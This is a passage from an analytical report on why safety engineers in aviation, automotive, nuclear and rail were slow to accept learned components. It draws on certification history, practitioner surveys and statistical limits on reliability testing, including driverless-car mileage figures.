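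One example is the VIPER microprocessor, which a British defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. Its promoters said the design had been proved correct, but mathematicians had proved only some of the links between the top-level specification and the circuits. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence over the claim. The company went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court had to rule on what counts as a proof.

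Adam, in *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans*, extends the argument to programs that other programs write. Software engineers who review code together behave much like mathematicians checking that a proof is right. Mathematicians find a computer-generated proof hard to accept because they cannot go through that social process, and Adam asks how anyone can come to trust automatically generated code. A network's weights pose the same problem, since reviewers cannot usefully read them together. On this view, reviewers who reject a network are partly objecting to losing a familiar way of reaching agreement.

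However, avionics engineers came to accept generated code. They qualify the program that generates the code and review the diagrams that the program works from. Developers could qualify a training algorithm too, but reviewers would then have to check training data instead of diagrams, and the data do not define what the network should do for inputs that fall between the examples. So engineers' reasons for treating generated code and trained networks differently are at least partly technical.

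MacKenzie's history suggests that every kind of evidence needs interpretation, but this does not mean that engineers' judgements are arbitrary. VIPER's critics could point to missing links in the proof, and anyone who could follow the mathematics could confirm the gaps.

### Trust that comes from long service

Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models have limits that no amount of rigour removes, so even the most careful assessment can contain errors that nobody can detect. By that reasoning, engineers should be unable to make airliners as reliable as they are, let alone know in advance how reliable they will be.

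A rough calculation supports the point about advance knowledge. Engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it happens less than once in a billion hours. If 25,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take 40 years, and nobody could change the design in the meantime.

Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from an enormous amount of flying. Investigators find faults that the tests missed, engineers correct them, and the next model keeps most of the corrected design, so evidence about the old aircraft largely applies to the new one. In an earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors and argues that sociologists are right to doubt calculations of very high reliability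 for reactors. There are far fewer reactors than airliners, so engineers have much less experience to learn from.

If Downer is right, assurance documents explain less of aviation's safety record than many engineers suppose. An assessor who rejects a neural network because it has no low-level requirements may be insisting on something that adds only a little to safety. This is probably the best argument that the resistance was cultural.

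But Downer's account also gives engineers a good reason to be wary. Suppose a supplier replaces the table in a fuel gauge with a neural network. Years of service with the old gauge are still good evidence about the sensors, wiring and display, but they reveal almost nothing about the network's mistakes. Each retraining may restart the service record, and with online learning a record never builds up. A learned component therefore lacks both the documents that assessors ask for and the service experience that, according to Downer, matters most.

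Service experience can also go out of date. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug broke away from a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer sees ominous implications in the anomaly of a flight being endangered by such a simple, preventable error. A service record reflects the work of the people who build and maintain an aircraft as well as its design, and those people can change while the design stays the same.

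Safety engineers' habit of looking for redundancy has probably influenced which learned components they will consider. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, describes redundancy as a "design paradigm" that frames how regulators judge all complex systems. An assessor with this habit will ask what takes over when the network is wrong, which may help to explain why so many proposals put a limiter, a safety shield or a second sensor next to the network. The habit has helped developers gain acceptance as often as it has prevented it.

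### Signs of habit in the record

Zakrzewski gave perhaps the most direct testimony in 2001, writing that neural networks' "reputation for unpredictability" had impeded their use in safety-critical applications. That reputation was about neural networks in general, so an engineer who rejected the fuel gauge because of it, without looking at the error limits that came with the gauge, would have been relying on culture. Still, this is one engineer's explanation, and Zakrzewski worked for a company with a network to offer. The reputation also had some basis, since other networks of the period did give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training.

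IEC 61508's recommendation against AI is a clearer sign of inertia. It appears in a table row about fault correction, but for years readers applied it to neural networks that do something else. The railway committee published its reasoning on trained models only later, so inertia explains the years before then better than it explains the present rule.

Some engineers still call frozen networks non-deterministic, more than twenty years after Zakrzewski answered that objection. By the test used here, an objection that persists after it has been answered is probably cultural. In this case, though, the engineers may just be using the wrong word for a real problem, which is how the network will behave on inputs it hasn't been tested on.

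### Two earlier newcomers to avionics software

Engineers may have been slow to accept learned components for reasons that aren't peculiar to machine learning. Avionics engineers seem to have been no faster to accept object-oriented programming and formal methods. Both had been around for decades when DO-178C came out in December 2011 with a separate supplement for each.

Object-oriented programs group data with the code that acts on them. A programmer can define a general kind of object, such as a valve, and then more specific kinds that behave differently. A program might contain this:

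```
for valve in valves:
    valve.close()
```

The second line may run one piece of code for a motor-driven valve and another for a spring-loaded one. If a test used only motor-driven valves, a simple coverage report would show the line as tested even if the code for the spring-loaded valve had a fault. Engineers also worried about programs that claim and release memory as they run, which might run out of memory in flight.

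C++, which made object-oriented programming common in industry, went on sale in 1985. The FAA and NASA held workshops on the problems with this style in the early 2000s, and a handbook followed in 2004. The 2011 supplement then set out what developers must show. For example, they can show that the code for each specific kind of valve passes all the tests written for valves in general, or they can test every piece of code that a given call might run. They must also show that the program manages its memory reliably.

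Formal methods can give stronger evidence than tests, because a proof can cover every input within its assumptions. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the avionics software standard, classed them as "alternative methods". Developers could use them but had to persuade the certification authority that the proof met the standard's objectives. Airbus replaced some unit tests with proofs for software on the A380, which entered service in 2007. The 2011 supplement set out when proofs could replace reviews and tests, and required developers to justify their claim that their method could not prove a false property.

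In 1991, an interim standard from Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal methods for safety-critical software, whereas the civil aviation committee only allowed them. The mathematics was the same in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. Different ideas about what counts as good evidence are probably part of it.

| Technique | A starting point | Accepted method in civil avionics | Years |
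|---|---|---|---|
| Object-oriented programming | C++ on sale, 1985 | 2011 supplement | 26 |
| Formal methods | Listed as an alternative, 1992 | 2011 supplement | 19 |
| Frozen neural networks | Zakrzewski's fuel-gauge paper, 2001 | Still a draft in December 2026 | 25 so far |

The starting points are debatable. Researchers were proving programs correct by the late 1960s, for instance, and counting from then would more than double the figure for formal methods. But on any reasonable choice of dates, the delay for neural networks has not been unusually long. This suggests that inertia, rather than a special prejudice against machine learning, explains the delay.

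Formal methods are the stronger case for the cultural explanation, since a lack of evidence can hardly explain why engineers were slow to adopt a technique that produces better evidence. But proof was also expensive, few engineers knew how to do it, and early tools could not handle large programs. The object-oriented case looks more like a technical dispute that ended when the committee worked out what to require. Learned components may be following the same course, although nobody has yet found a test for large image networks equivalent to testing every kind of valve.

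### When caution is a reasoned policy

A preference for familiar methods can be sensible even when it looks like prejudice. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, after small fatigue cracks along a joint had linked up. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a disaster*, uses the accident to argue that some failures are nobody's fault and could not have been foreseen, because engineers' knowledge at the time was incomplete. Engineers who expect such failures will reasonably expect more of them from a technology they have used less.

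A calculation with invented numbers shows why the same test results can justify different decisions. Say that a test programme exposes nine out of ten serious hidden flaws and never fails a sound design. An engineer thinks that one in 1,000 designs of a familiar kind has such a flaw, but that one in ten designs of a new kind does. If *p* is that starting probability, the chance that a design still has a flaw after passing is:

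```
0.1*p / (0.1*p + 1 − p)

familiar kind, p = 0.001:   about 1 in 10,000
new kind, p = 0.1:          about 1 in 91
```

The engineer can therefore accept the familiar design and reject the new one without being inconsistent. Culture affects the engineer's estimate of *p*. Too few designs of the new kind exist for anyone to have counted how often they are flawed, so engineers rely on training, anecdotes and reputation instead.

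The calculation also limits how much caution is justified, because better evidence should shrink the difference between the two cases. If a proof rules out large errors over the whole range of inputs, as Zakrzewski's method was meant to do, the starting probability of such errors hardly matters. An engineer would then need another reason to reject the network. Nobody knows whether engineers rejected the fuel gauge over such errors despite evidence of this kind.

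Caution also becomes harder to defend if it prevents anyone from gathering the experience that would justify relaxing it. A rule that requires a service record but leaves no way to build one is in effect a ban, even if nobody intended that. The NRC avoided this problem with sensor monitoring by letting plants use the new method while technicians continued to calibrate some instruments by hand. Developers can similarly run a network alongside the existing system and record its outputs without acting on them.

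### What practitioners said in 2017

Two surveys in the summer of 2017 asked engineers for their reasons. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018), in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, collected answers from 124 people who work on safety-critical systems, 93 of whom finished the questionnaire. They recruited mainly through online groups and mailing lists. The most common countries were Germany, Britain and the United States, and the most common fields were aerospace and automotive.

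One question asked how adequate the applicable standards and methods were for ensuring safety in seven kinds of application. AI and machine learning came out worst:

| Application | Not adequate | Slightly adequate | Adequate or very adequate | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 48 | 23 | 8 | 22 |
| Self-adaptive systems | 31 | 26 | 11 | 32 |
| Highly automated driving | 30 | 33 | 16 | 22 |
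| Highly automated air traffic control | 10 | 26 | 36 | 29 |

Of the 79 people with an opinion on machine learning, 61 per cent called the standards and methods inadequate, compared with 14 per cent for air traffic control. This shows strong dissatisfaction, but not what the respondents wanted. A supporter of neural networks who thought the standards were out of date could give the same answer as an opponent who thought no adequate method existed.

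Other answers fit Downer's account of how engineers come to trust a system. Of 97 respondents, 89 rated experience from earlier safety projects as having high or very high value as a source of knowledge for safety decisions. Expert opinion got that rating from 80 of 95, and inspection checklists from only 50 of 95. A team assessing its first learned component has little such experience and may know few experts, so it would probably be cautious even if its members had nothing against machine learning.

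Eighty-six of 96 respondents agreed that safety practitioners must adapt their skills to new technologies. This is weak evidence that they were open to change, because people seldom describe themselves as unwilling to learn. One respondent complained of "too much faith in testing" and a "reluctance to use formal methods", which supports the cultural explanation for the earlier case of formal methods.

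*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) asked 49 practitioners directly about machine learning. Twenty worked mainly on cars, 14 in aerospace and five on railways. Twenty-nine agreed that using machine learning in safety-critical applications would be important to their organisation, and eight disagreed. The same number, 29, agreed that their organisation regarded verifying and validating such features as particularly difficult. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared.

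Borg and colleagues then asked how important each of seven challenges was. Robustness, meaning correct behaviour despite bad inputs or harsh conditions, came first, and 29 of the 49 people surveyed called it extremely important. Respondents also considered the other six important, including the lack of transparency and the huge number of possible inputs. They saw simulated test cases as the most promising solution.

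Survey respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to rate two of the challenges, transparency and the number of possible inputs, as more important. The rank correlations were 0.61 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Borg and colleagues suggest that non-experts find these two problems hard to grasp. The sample was small and no respondent claimed to be an expert, but the result does not fit the view that resistance came mainly from ignorance.

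The free-text answers also suggest that culture played a part. Three people named "intrinsic non-determinism" as the main challenge, although a frozen network is deterministic. Two others wrote that conservatism is fundamental to functional safety, and one of them called machine learning the "end of predictability". An experienced aerospace manager, however, remarked that people had called the same thing neural nets 30 years earlier. The manager advised assuming that the classifier will sometimes be wrong and preparing the rest of the system for its errors.

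Both surveys are nine years old and predate ISO/PAS 8800, TR 5469 and the draft aviation rules. They are therefore poor evidence of what engineers think in 2026, though still good evidence of opinion before those documents were written.

### Ten interviews, and a different set of habits

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. The interviewees worked at five companies and in academic research, and included function developers, a data scientist, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. Most dealt with vehicle systems. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered how the teams chose training data and monitored models in use.

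Five interviewees said that the safety standards in their companies gave no suitable guidance on developing machine-learning models. One pointed out that ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but only prescribes a process for software, so a developer whose software is right most of the time has no target failure rate. Another wanted the standard to cover whether the training data are representative. These interviewees were trying to use machine learning, yet they made much the same complaints as the engineers who resisted it, which makes it less likely that the resisters invented the problem.

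Four interviewees also described a lack of guidelines for selecting training data, and Heyn and colleagues found that development teams sometimes relied on "grown habits" that nobody had properly documented. One team had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions", and the interviewee asked what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. An assessor who asked such a team to trace the requirement to the data would get a poor answer, but a better-documented process would fix part of that problem.

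Four interviewees called the model a black box, one of them because the supplier that built it would not disclose the details. Such commercial secrecy is neither a technical limit nor a habit of safety engineers, and a contract could remove it.

Some teams handled the lack of guidance by adding conventional software to monitor the model and basing the safety argument on that software. One interviewee objected that safety had moved "from the model to the monitor", when it ought to come from both. Monitors also need memory and computing power, which are scarce in a car, and an over-cautious monitor rejects some of the model's correct answers.

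### What self-report leaves out

None of these studies can measure how much culture contributed. People can report the reasons they are aware of, but habits and shared assumptions influence them partly because they go unnoticed. Borg et al. listed only technical challenges, so respondents who blamed their colleagues' attitudes or a slow committee could say so only in a free-text answer. Most respondents also volunteered, which probably brought in people interested in the subject and left out those who had dismissed it.

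The existing surveys and interviews record opinions about machine learning in general, not decisions about whether to accept a particular component. A more revealing study would give assessors the same error limits, test results and service conditions for a component, but tell half of them that it is a neural network and the other half that it is a lookup table. If the label changed their verdicts, the cause would have to be culture or a reasoned prior belief, and follow-up questions might show which.

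### A literature count that surprised its authors

What researchers choose to work on gives some indirect evidence. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that people were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems much faster than anyone was checking whether that was safe. To test this, they went through six years of papers, from 2015 to 2020, in 16 journals and conferences on safety, software engineering and machine learning. They found 140 relevant papers, some of which fell into more than one group:

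| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | 38 |
| The safety of systems that contain machine learning | 36 |
| Using machine learning to analyse safety | 74 |

Askarpour and colleagues had expected the first figure to be far larger than the second, but the two were almost equal, which they thought was "too good to be true". They guessed that many researchers who put machine learning into a vehicle never describe the vehicle as safety-critical, so a search for safety terms would miss their papers. They therefore also searched two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport for machine-learning terms alone, and found the gap they had expected. In six years, one conference had no papers on the safety of systems containing machine learning, and the other had only a couple.

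The changed search method may account for some of the gap, because it counts every machine-learning paper at those two conferences as being about a safety-critical system. But it is unlikely to explain the almost complete absence of papers on safety. In the car industry at least, developers and safety researchers seem to have published in different places.

The third row of the table is more relevant to safety engineers' attitudes. In the safety journals and conferences, 51 papers used machine learning to analyse safety, for example by finding patterns in accident records, while only 15 examined the safety of systems that contain it. Safety researchers evidently did not dislike the technique in general, since they were willing to use it where a person would review the result. Nuclear engineers and railway companies have accepted it under the same condition.

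Borg and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on verifying learning systems and found that most came from two periods. Twenty-nine appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly on adaptive flight control, and another 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016, mostly on cars. The reviewers thought carmakers could learn a good deal from the earlier aerospace work.

### The National Academies on two cultures

The National Academies made the differences between machine-learning and safety engineers the central finding of their 2025 report. The committee writes that "differences of culture and approach" make it hard to close the "safety gap" between the accuracy of image classifiers and the failure rates expected of safety-critical systems. Machine-learning researchers generally do not write formal specifications or analyse how each part might fail, while safety standards call for traceable and interpretable components.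 The committee also found "minimal interaction" between the two communities.

The committee calls safety engineers sceptical of AI models and wants them to "embrace the distinctive attributes" of machine learning. It is harsher on machine-learning researchers, who, it says, seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. These researchers also prefer general-purpose methods and often train on data collected for another purpose. As a result, nobody has written down the conditions a model should handle, so it is hard to tell whether the training data cover them.

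Culture can cause a technical problem without being the reason an assessor objects to it, which complicates the choice between technical and cultural explanations. An assessor who objects that the coverage of the data is undefined is making a technical objection. But the coverage may be undefined because of how machine-learning researchers like to work, and a team with different habits could have planned its data collection from the start.

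In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) looked at the same divide from the machine-learning side. They interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies and introduced them to two methods from safety engineering. One was failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each function can fail and scores each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it. Rismani and colleagues concluded that the methods could give useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's "fast-paced culture". The interviewees worked on social and ethical risks, such as unfair treatment by a classifier, so their views may not carry over to people who build braking systems.

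Heyn and colleagues' interviewees tried to reason about how a model might fail but could not, because they saw only its inputs and outputs. A slower, more careful team would have the same difficulty with a large network, so pace is not the only obstacle to that method.

The National Academies' own proposals also suggest that the problem is only partly cultural. The committee asks for joint conferences, training and a new engineering discipline, which are remedies for a cultural problem. But most of its research agenda concerns things engineers cannot yet do well with large networks. These include measuring how uncertain a model is about a particular input, recognising when an input lies outside the model's competence, and tracing an error back to the data that caused it. Closer contact between the two communities might speed up this research, but until it succeeds, assessors will often have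 to go without such evidence when they ask for it.

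## Do the technical objections single out learned components?

Nobody has shown by testing that a complex hand-written flight control program has a dangerous failure less than once in a billion hours, yet regulators have certified such programs for decades. An engineer who demands such test evidence only from a neural network applies a double standard, unless the hand-written program has other evidence that the network lacks.

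### How long a test has to run

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing falls short. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, both consider a system that fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). Engineers who want to rule out a rate as high as λ choose *α*, the chance of being misled that they will accept, and run the test until:

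```
e^(−λT) = α        so        T = −ln(α) / λ
```

For 95 per cent confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(0.05) is about 3. The system must therefore run without failure for about three times the average gap between failures at the rate λ.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours | One unit | 1,000 units running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
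| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |

The strictest target, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a critical system meeting this target still has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

The formula is valid only if the test conditions match those in service and occur in the same proportions. The software must also stay the same during the test and afterwards. Testers must recognise every failure, so they need to know the right answer each time.

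The formula is the same whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the software. Both papers were about conventional programs. Littlewood and Strigini add that replacing software with equally complex hardware would not help, because the hardware could also contain design faults.

### Repairs, redundancy and faster tests

Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the faults already fixed in one program, whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain longest rarely cause a failure.

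Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, which works well if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are probably difficult for all the teams.

Butler and Finelli show that a test could easily miss a tendency for software versions to fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. They might actually fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, and a century of testing would still probably not reveal it. A carmaker has the same problem if it multiplies the miss rates of a camera's neural network and a radar to estimate how often both miss.

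Running tests faster than real time is more promising. Butler and Finelli found that it could work if a system receives inputs slowly and a computer can test each one quickly. But they saw little hope for flight control, where the software may process ten or more inputs a second and a test usually takes at least as long as real operation.

The neural-network fuel gauge is a much better candidate for random testing. If it makes one estimate a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ bad estimates per hour means a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per estimate. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 11 trillion random samples without a failure, which would take about six days at Zakrzewski's speed of 20 million evaluations a second. A small frozen network may therefore be easier to test to the strictest target than a conventional flight control program.

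The result would still be only as good as the samples and the table of correct answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the main doubt then moves to the test equipment and the source of the correct answers. For a pedestrian detector, people usually supply the answers by labelling pictures. If they mislabel one picture in 1,000, a test against their labels provides little evidence about errors much rarer than that.

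### What engineers rely on instead

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or no longer trying to measure whether software met it. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s took the first option. Under it, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add a separate system. About 30,000 realistic simulated demands without a failure would support that figure.

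DO-178, civil aviation's software guidance, sets no failure rates for software because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrased this as requiring a very low failure probability but, since nobody could prove that software met this requirement, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

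The other methods include reviews, traceability, coverage, simple design and experience with earlier products. They all seem sensible, but evidence that they reduce failures is thin. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found "little hard evidence" for the practices that standards recommend. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what failure rate a developer could claim after following the practices for a particular SIL.

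A development method's good record gives only limited assurance that the next product will meet its target. If the method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and engineers knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, so the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

| Evidence | Weakness in conventional software | What a trained network can offer |
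|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | Reviewers can overlook a missing requirement | A review of the top-level requirements and the data |
| Traceability | A link does not prove that the code is right | Links from requirements to data, but not to weights |
| Structural coverage | Code can run during a test and still be wrong | Almost nothing, since one input can run all the code |
| Simplicity | No good statistics on how often simple programs fail | Direct analysis, if the network is small |
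| Service history | New versions can contain new faults | Experience with one frozen version |
| Proof | The specification may not match the real world | Proofs for small networks, limited ones for large networks |

Large networks therefore lack several kinds of evidence that engineers accept for conventional code, though nobody has measured how much that evidence is worth.

There is, however, a good argument for treating the two differently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that careful development is mainly evidence that a program may contain no faults at all. It does not directly support any particular failure rate. Suppose that reviewers are 99.9 per cent sure that a braking program is free of dangerous faults, and that tests show it fails no more than once in 100,000 hours even if they are wrong. The average failure rate they should expect is then:

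```
0.001 * 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour
```

The 99.9 per cent figure is invented, and real reviewers would struggle to justify it. But the developers of a pedestrian detector cannot make this argument, because they know that the detector will sometimes be wrong. The probability that it is imperfect is therefore 1, and the expected failure rate stays at 10⁻⁵. This is a technical reason to accept less testing for the braking program than for the detector. The same reason does not count against a small network if engineers have proved that its error stays within a safe limit for every input.

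Small networks have one advantage over ordinary code. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers cannot assume continuity when they validate software, because a program can behave correctly for one input and completely differently for a very similar one. The output of a small network like the fuel gauge changes gradually, so Zakrzewski could use a limit on its rate of change to bound the error between test points. For a large image network, that limit may be too loose to be useful.

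Engineers also cannot reject a network merely because the evidence for it is statistical. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 advises against AI at SIL 4 but highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software. According to the standard, however, such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability. Ladkin calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial, so engineers disagree about this evidence for conventional programs too.

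### Road deaths and driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, using miles instead of hours. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer's cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no developer could demonstrate safety by test driving before putting its cars on sale.

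The required distance has hardly changed. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the distance 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise it to 303 million. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12 for January to June, which would lower it to 267 million. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is far enough under the National Safety Council's rate but not under the other two.

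None of these rates is a fair benchmark for Waymo's cars, which drive mostly in cities, because the rates also cover country roads, freeways and motorcycles. Kalra and Paddock note that motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so leaving motorcyclists out would lower the human rate and increase the distance required.

The calculation also assumes that nobody has died in a crash involving one of the cars, whoever was at fault. That stopped being true in January 2025, when a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. With one death, the required distance at a rate of 1.10 rises to 431 million miles, and with two, to 572 million. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to the end of March, and its fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 431 million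 in about spring 2027. A developer could exclude deaths that its cars did not cause, but would then need a human benchmark with the same exclusion.

Even 272 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show that their death rate was 20 per cent lower, or 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters little at 5 billion miles, with about 43 expected deaths, but it would matter for a much safer fleet. A fleet with a fifth of the average death rate would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in 272 million miles.

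Waymo has driven more than the 161 million miles needed, by Kalra and Paddock's method, to detect a 20 per cent reduction in injuries. Its record is therefore good evidence about injuries but, as Koopman argues, not yet about deaths, which are rarer.

Software updates weaken the evidence further. If Waymo changed its software every quarter and counted only the miles of the latest version, 50 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below 6 per 100 million, more than five times the national rate. Discarding all the earlier miles after a small change is too strict, but developers need some reason to keep counting them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much harm this could do. With ordinary code, developers can list the changed lines and examine everything that depends on them. Retraining can alter weights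 throughout a network, which makes such a list nearly useless. The problem therefore affects all software but is worse for networks that developers often retrain.

### Does the DAL C ceiling follow the limits of testing?

These calculations seem at first to explain why the draft avionics standard goes no higher than DAL C. FAA guidance expects the "major" failures associated with DAL C no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take one year to accumulate the necessary 300,000 hours. For hazardous failures, which correspond to DAL B, the guidance expects no more than about one in ten million hours, and the same fleet would need a century. Butler and Finelli set the boundary of what they call "ultrareliability" at the same rate, 10⁻⁷ per hour.

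This is probably a coincidence. The committee gave novelty as its reason for the ceiling, not testing. Completing all the DAL C work also does not show that software fails less than once in 100,000 hours, because a DAL is not a failure rate. A new network would not have a fleet's worth of flight hours when it came up for approval, unless the developer had first run it on aircraft without letting it act.

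A ceiling based on testing would also have to vary between components. Readers of Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper often thought it proposed fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The two reply that they never proposed any and that applying the same limit to every system would be absurd. Six days of sampling might support a strict claim about a fuel gauge, but no feasible test would support the same claim about a camera that looks for other aircraft.

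### What is peculiar to learned perception

One problem these calculations leave out is that nobody can fully specify a camera network's job. Ladkin distinguishes precise domains, in which every question has a definite answer, from vague ones. The mass of fuel in a tank is precise, but "Is that a pedestrian?" is vague in borderline cases, such as a child sitting in a shopping trolley or a mannequin on the pavement. A hand-written detector would have the same problem, because it comes from the task.

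Learning does add to the problem, though. A programmer has to choose a rule for the mannequin, which a reviewer can then read, whereas training data may leave the choice open. Ladkin cites research suggesting that some trained networks are "underspecified", and other research in which the order of the training examples affected a network's decisions. Two networks could therefore learn from the same pictures, get the same test score and still treat the mannequin differently. An assessor who had approved one would not know how the other would behave.

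Changed conditions are a problem for every program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that there is no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. Suppose tests show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in ordinary conditions, but the system spends one hour in 1,000 in conditions the tests left out, where it fails once in 10,000 hours. Its overall failure rate is then about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the tested rate.

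Engineers can protect conventional code better against unfamiliar inputs. They can often tell from the code how a program will handle an unusual pressure reading, and they can make it reject readings outside a stated range. A range check would not catch an unfamiliar camera image, because every pixel in a picture of a strange roadworks layout has an ordinary brightness and only the combination is new. The objection is therefore much stronger against a neural network that interprets camera images, although the conventional parts of a driverless car can also fail in new conditions. Waymo's cars had a good record on city streets but still drove into construction zones on freeways, and the neural network may not have been to blame.

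The formula does not apply to adversarial inputs, because it assumes that failures occur at random. An attacker looks for the one input in a trillion that random tests would almost certainly miss. Attackers also exploit ordinary software, but they usually need some way to send data to the computer, and programmers can normally correct the fault once they find it. To fool a neural network that processes camera images, an attacker may only need to change an object that the camera will see. Retraining the network to resist one such change may leave it vulnerable to others.

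These objections hardly apply to the frozen fuel gauge, which has a table of correct answers and inputs with known ranges. An attacker would have to tamper with the aircraft's sensors, and that would also cause errors in a conventional gauge.

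## Why did four industries reach different rules?

Engineers in all four industries could read the same research and train the same kinds of network. By the end of 2026, however, they let learned components do very different jobs:

| Industry | Highest role known to be allowed | First dedicated guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Detecting people and traffic for a car with no driver | 2024 |
| Aircraft | Advising pilots at DAL D, by agreement on one project (a draft standard goes up to DAL C) | 2021 |
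| Nuclear | Checking instruments and advising staff | 2024 |
| Railways | Tasks on which safety does not depend, such as predicting faults | 2023 |

The dates involve some judgement. The aviation date is 2021, when EASA issued its first guidance on machine learning that assists people. The railway date is that of the entry on machine learning in EN 50716. The car date is that of ISO/PAS 8800, because UL 4600, from 2020, deals with the whole vehicle. The nuclear date is that of a joint paper by three national regulators. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that the paper set out no specific regulatory steps. By these dates, carmakers were among the last to get guidance written for learned components, although they have given those components the most responsibility.

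### Who has to approve it

Aircraft and reactors need official approval before use, but American cars do not. This is not the main reason the industries' rules differ, because learned components also do important jobs where approval is required. California requires a permit for driverless taxis, and it gave Waymo one. The state also approves engine diagnostics, and Ford still put a neural network into production to detect misfires.

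On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafters had prepared two texts: one for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation that also suits countries that do not, such as the United States.

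According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It also requires a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment. The entry also records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that both texts relied more on these three requirements than on pass-or-fail tests. The drafters therefore wanted much the same evidence whether or not an official has to approve the car first.

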